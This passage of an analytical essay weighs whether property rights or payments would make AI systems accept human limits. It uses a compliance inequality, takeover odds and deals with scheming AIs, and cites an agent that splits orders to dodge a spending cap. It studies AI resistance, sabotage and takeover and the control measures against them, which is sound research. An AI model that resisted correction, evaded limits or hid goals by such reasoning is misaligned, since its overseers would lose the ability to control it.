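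Coordination could also be a problem if AIs were much better at it than people. Humans cooperate with each other but rarely with animals. Assadi answers that AIs can talk to us, whereas we can't explain a trade to an ant. Assadi adds that Amazon leaves an ice cream seller's property alone despite being far better organized. But Amazon and the seller share a legal system, and Assadi concedes that things have gone much worse when a powerful society suddenly met a weaker one that did not share its laws, citing the British colonization of Tasmania among other examples.

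Property rights might also change which AIs companies build. If AIs could keep their wages, a company would recover its training costs only from AIs that chose to hand over some of their wages, so Assadi expects companies to put more work into alignment. Filan replied on AXRP that a company able to train an AI to give up its wages could probably train it to do anything else the company wanted, in which case property rights would add little safety. Assadi answered that later generations of AIs may drift from the values of the first, and property rights would still protect people then. Assadi also suggested a compromise in which the company keeps a share of each AI's earnings.

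### From keeping the peace to accepting a limit

Both arguments are about whether AIs would attack people or seize their property, but an AI can break a limit without doing either. A purchasing agent with its own money could split a $600 order to get around a $500 per-order limit and continue trading peacefully. Salib and Goldstein's game has no move that represents this kind of violation.

Assadi's argument could even work against the people who impose a limit. If a regulator forbade an AI to use processors it owned, other AIs might fear that they would be next. Narrow, predictable limits would probably cause little alarm, since people accept building codes without expecting the state to take their houses, but a sudden, open-ended freeze might cause much more. Even an AI that wants to protect property in general has no particular reason to obey a spending cap.

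A simple inequality shows what else has to be true. As an illustration, suppose complying with a limit is worth K to a system. If it resists, it succeeds with probability p and gets V, and otherwise it gets F. It complies if

K ≥ pV + (1 − p)F.

With invented values of V = 100 and F = 0, the system would act as follows:

| What people do | K | p | Value of resisting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
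| Confiscate the system's resources | 2 | 0.05 | 5 | It resists |
| Limit its powers and leave its resources | 10 | 0.05 | 5 | It complies |
| The same, but the resources help it resist | 10 | 0.15 | 15 | It resists |

When F is 0, the system complies as long as p is no higher than K ÷ V. Leaving its resources in place raises that threshold from 2% to 10%, which improves safety if p stays at 5%. But if the resources raise p to 15%, the system has more reason to resist than it would under confiscation, because resisting beats complying by 5 rather than 3. The outcome therefore depends on whether the system can use its resources to buy back the powers it has lost.

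Property also gives a system a reason to comply only if the system could lose it by resisting. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should own its weights and the computing power it needs, and that this ownership should be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. Suppose those resources are worth 10 and the system keeps them even after failed resistance. F is then 10 instead of 0, and with p at 0.05, resisting is worth 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5, more than the 10 it gets by complying. Resisting would be worth more than complying at any p above zero, unless the system lost something else when it failed.

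*Against Coercion* considers a similar objection, that an AI might use its security to prepare a takeover in secret. The paper answers that people and other AIs would share an interest in stopping it. That would lower p, but a secure AI would still need something to lose.

Small workarounds are harder to deter than takeovers. If cheating is rarely caught, the fine has to be large. Suppose a system with resources worth 10 can gain 1 by getting around a limit, but loses the gain if caught. If it is caught one time in ten, the fine would have to be 9 of its 10 to deter it. If it is caught half the time, a fine of 1 would be enough. Salib and Goldstein accept that penalties may have to look severe, because they should reflect how much a violation helps an AI gain power, even if it does no immediate harm. They also warn that excessive penalties could make peaceful trade impossible. Better detection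 would reduce the need for severe penalties.

The inequality assumes that a system weighs these outcomes consistently. The Claude model that convinced itself the internet was a simulation would not have worried about losing its property, because it did not think anything real was at stake. A corrigible system would accept correction without property as an incentive.

### Wealth that makes resistance easier

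The third row of the table contains the most serious objection to giving AIs property. Salib and Goldstein reply that property increases the danger only in a narrow case, where the AI starts out moderately powerful, uses its wealth to become much more powerful, and ends up so strong that it neither fears a conflict nor gains from trade. In their model, an AI without rights would attack anyway, so granting rights can at worst delay the conflict. They admit that people might be less likely to win a later conflict.

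This reply depends on the assumption that conflict is almost certain if AIs have no rights. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a different game might describe the situation better, such as one in which each side prefers peace if the other does. In that case, the conflict might never have happened, and giving AIs wealth could create a danger where there was little before.

Arbel and colleagues argue that misaligned AIs would seek resources anyway, and would do so less visibly if the law gave them no way to hold resources openly. A court can confiscate the assets of a registered AI-run corporation and dissolve it. The argument is persuasive for money in a bank, but less so for processors that the AI controls itself, or for an AI that has become too powerful for a court to stop.

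The share of resources an AI would want in return for peace also grows as its chances of winning a war improve. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 80% = 40% of the original resources to the AI, so it would want more than that to stay at peace. An AI that received that much might soon have better than even chances, and could then demand still more.

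Salib and Goldstein suggest ways for people to keep conflict unattractive to AIs as AIs grow richer. A shutdown system that worked only some of the time could still make an attack too risky by lowering p in the inequality. An emergency mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs took over, hurting AIs more than people, could do the same by lowering V. Both would need protection from the AIs they were meant to deter.

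### If human labor loses its value

Trade gives an AI a reason to keep the peace only if people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people may have something to sell even when AIs are better at everything. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. She is better off paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI that is short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use its computing for more valuable work.

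Keeping its property gives an AI system reason to accept limits only if the system is short of something people don't need. If it is short of energy, keeping people alive uses up energy it wants, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then do better to seize the world's power supply.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, calculates when trade with an AI that doesn't care about people can leave both sides better off. Let θ be the fraction of its full productivity that the AI would keep without people. People need a share x₁ of all resources to keep supplying labor and infrastructure, and a share x₂ to be as well off as they were before AI. Trade can benefit both sides only if

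θ < 1 − max(x₁, x₂).

Suppose x₁ is 20% and x₂ is 10%. If the AI pays people 20% of the resources, it keeps 80% and uses them at full productivity. It gains by paying if it would be only 70% as productive without people, but does better by taking everything if it would be 90% as productive.

People could still get a good deal by threatening to do damage. If the AI needed nothing from them, they would have to be able to destroy more than 10% of what it could produce with all the resources. Mohseni expects that to become harder as AI improves, because the same damage would be a smaller fraction of a more capable AI's output. Without that threat, the two sides might still reach a peaceful agreement, but it could leave people worse off than before AI existed. Each side accepts any agreement that is better for it than a breakdown, and people could lose land and energy they now have if talks broke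 down.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about theft. An AI that needs zinc would rather steal it than pay for it, and will buy it only if the zinc's owners can credibly threaten a sanction. The threat is credible if carrying it out would hurt people less than the theft does. An AI's respect for property would then depend on human enforcement, as its respect for other limits does.

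Assadi's argument avoids the problem of useless labor, since it relies on AIs' fear of each other. But that fear would protect only what people still owned. Someone with no savings and no job could starve without any AI violating a property right.

### Paying for cooperation

A smaller step would be to pay AIs for cooperating, without giving them full property rights. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) explains why this could be cheap or unaffordable, depending on how an AI values money. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and values every additional dollar equally. People would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate. But if extra money soon stopped mattering to the AI, it could prefer a small, fairly certain payment to a 50% chance of everything.

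The proposal is therefore to train AIs to value wealth w roughly according to

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is in dollars. This value rises quickly at first and never exceeds 1. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay, and that a failed rebellion would leave it with nothing, it cooperates if

0.51 × u(payment) > 0.50.

A payment of about $394 is enough, or about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future money at 10% a year. Such small sums would barely help it take over, so they largely avoid the problem of wealth raising p. If copies of an AI do not care about each other's income, people would have to pay each copy separately, but they could afford to at these prices.

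An AI can also be too risk-averse, in which case it might prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of being paid $394. An AI 10,000 times less risk-averse than the one in the main example would need about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be a bargain for very valuable work. The payments fail if the AI thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. Developers would also have to instill this attitude to money reliably, and the proposal recommends that they start by measuring how risk-averse their current models are.

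Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on AIs that have secret goals, have little chance of taking over, and expect more capable successors to replace them soon. Such an AI has few good alternatives to a deal. If p is 0.01, V is 100 and F is 0, any K of 1 or more is enough. The AI might reveal its real goals, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws it has found. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests.

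Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools to check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. If it had, it could spend the money on anything harmless. Unlike inalienable property, the money could be taken away if the AI cheated.

### Whether an AI would believe the offer

Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to trust human promises for the same reason that people trust a regular customer, who would lose future business by cheating. But an AI may find it hard to tell whether it is dealing with a real trading partner. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes AIs as very vulnerable in this respect, because people have so much control over what AIs see. Developers also sometimes train models to believe invented facts, so an AI could reasonably suspect that an offer of payment was another test. A larger offer might make up for some of this doubt, but an implausibly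 large one may be even harder to believe.

Redwood Research suggests that developers build a record of keeping their promises to AIs. They could also reserve a marker that only they can put in a prompt, and never lie to a model when it is present. The foundation would help too, since the AI would mainly have to trust the foundation's trustees instead of the developer. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favors deals that both sides can complete and check soon, because these don't depend on promises about the distant future. A developer limiting an AI's powers could, for example, pay it each week after checking that it stayed within its permissions. These payments would give the AI no reason to avoid violations that the checks could not detect.
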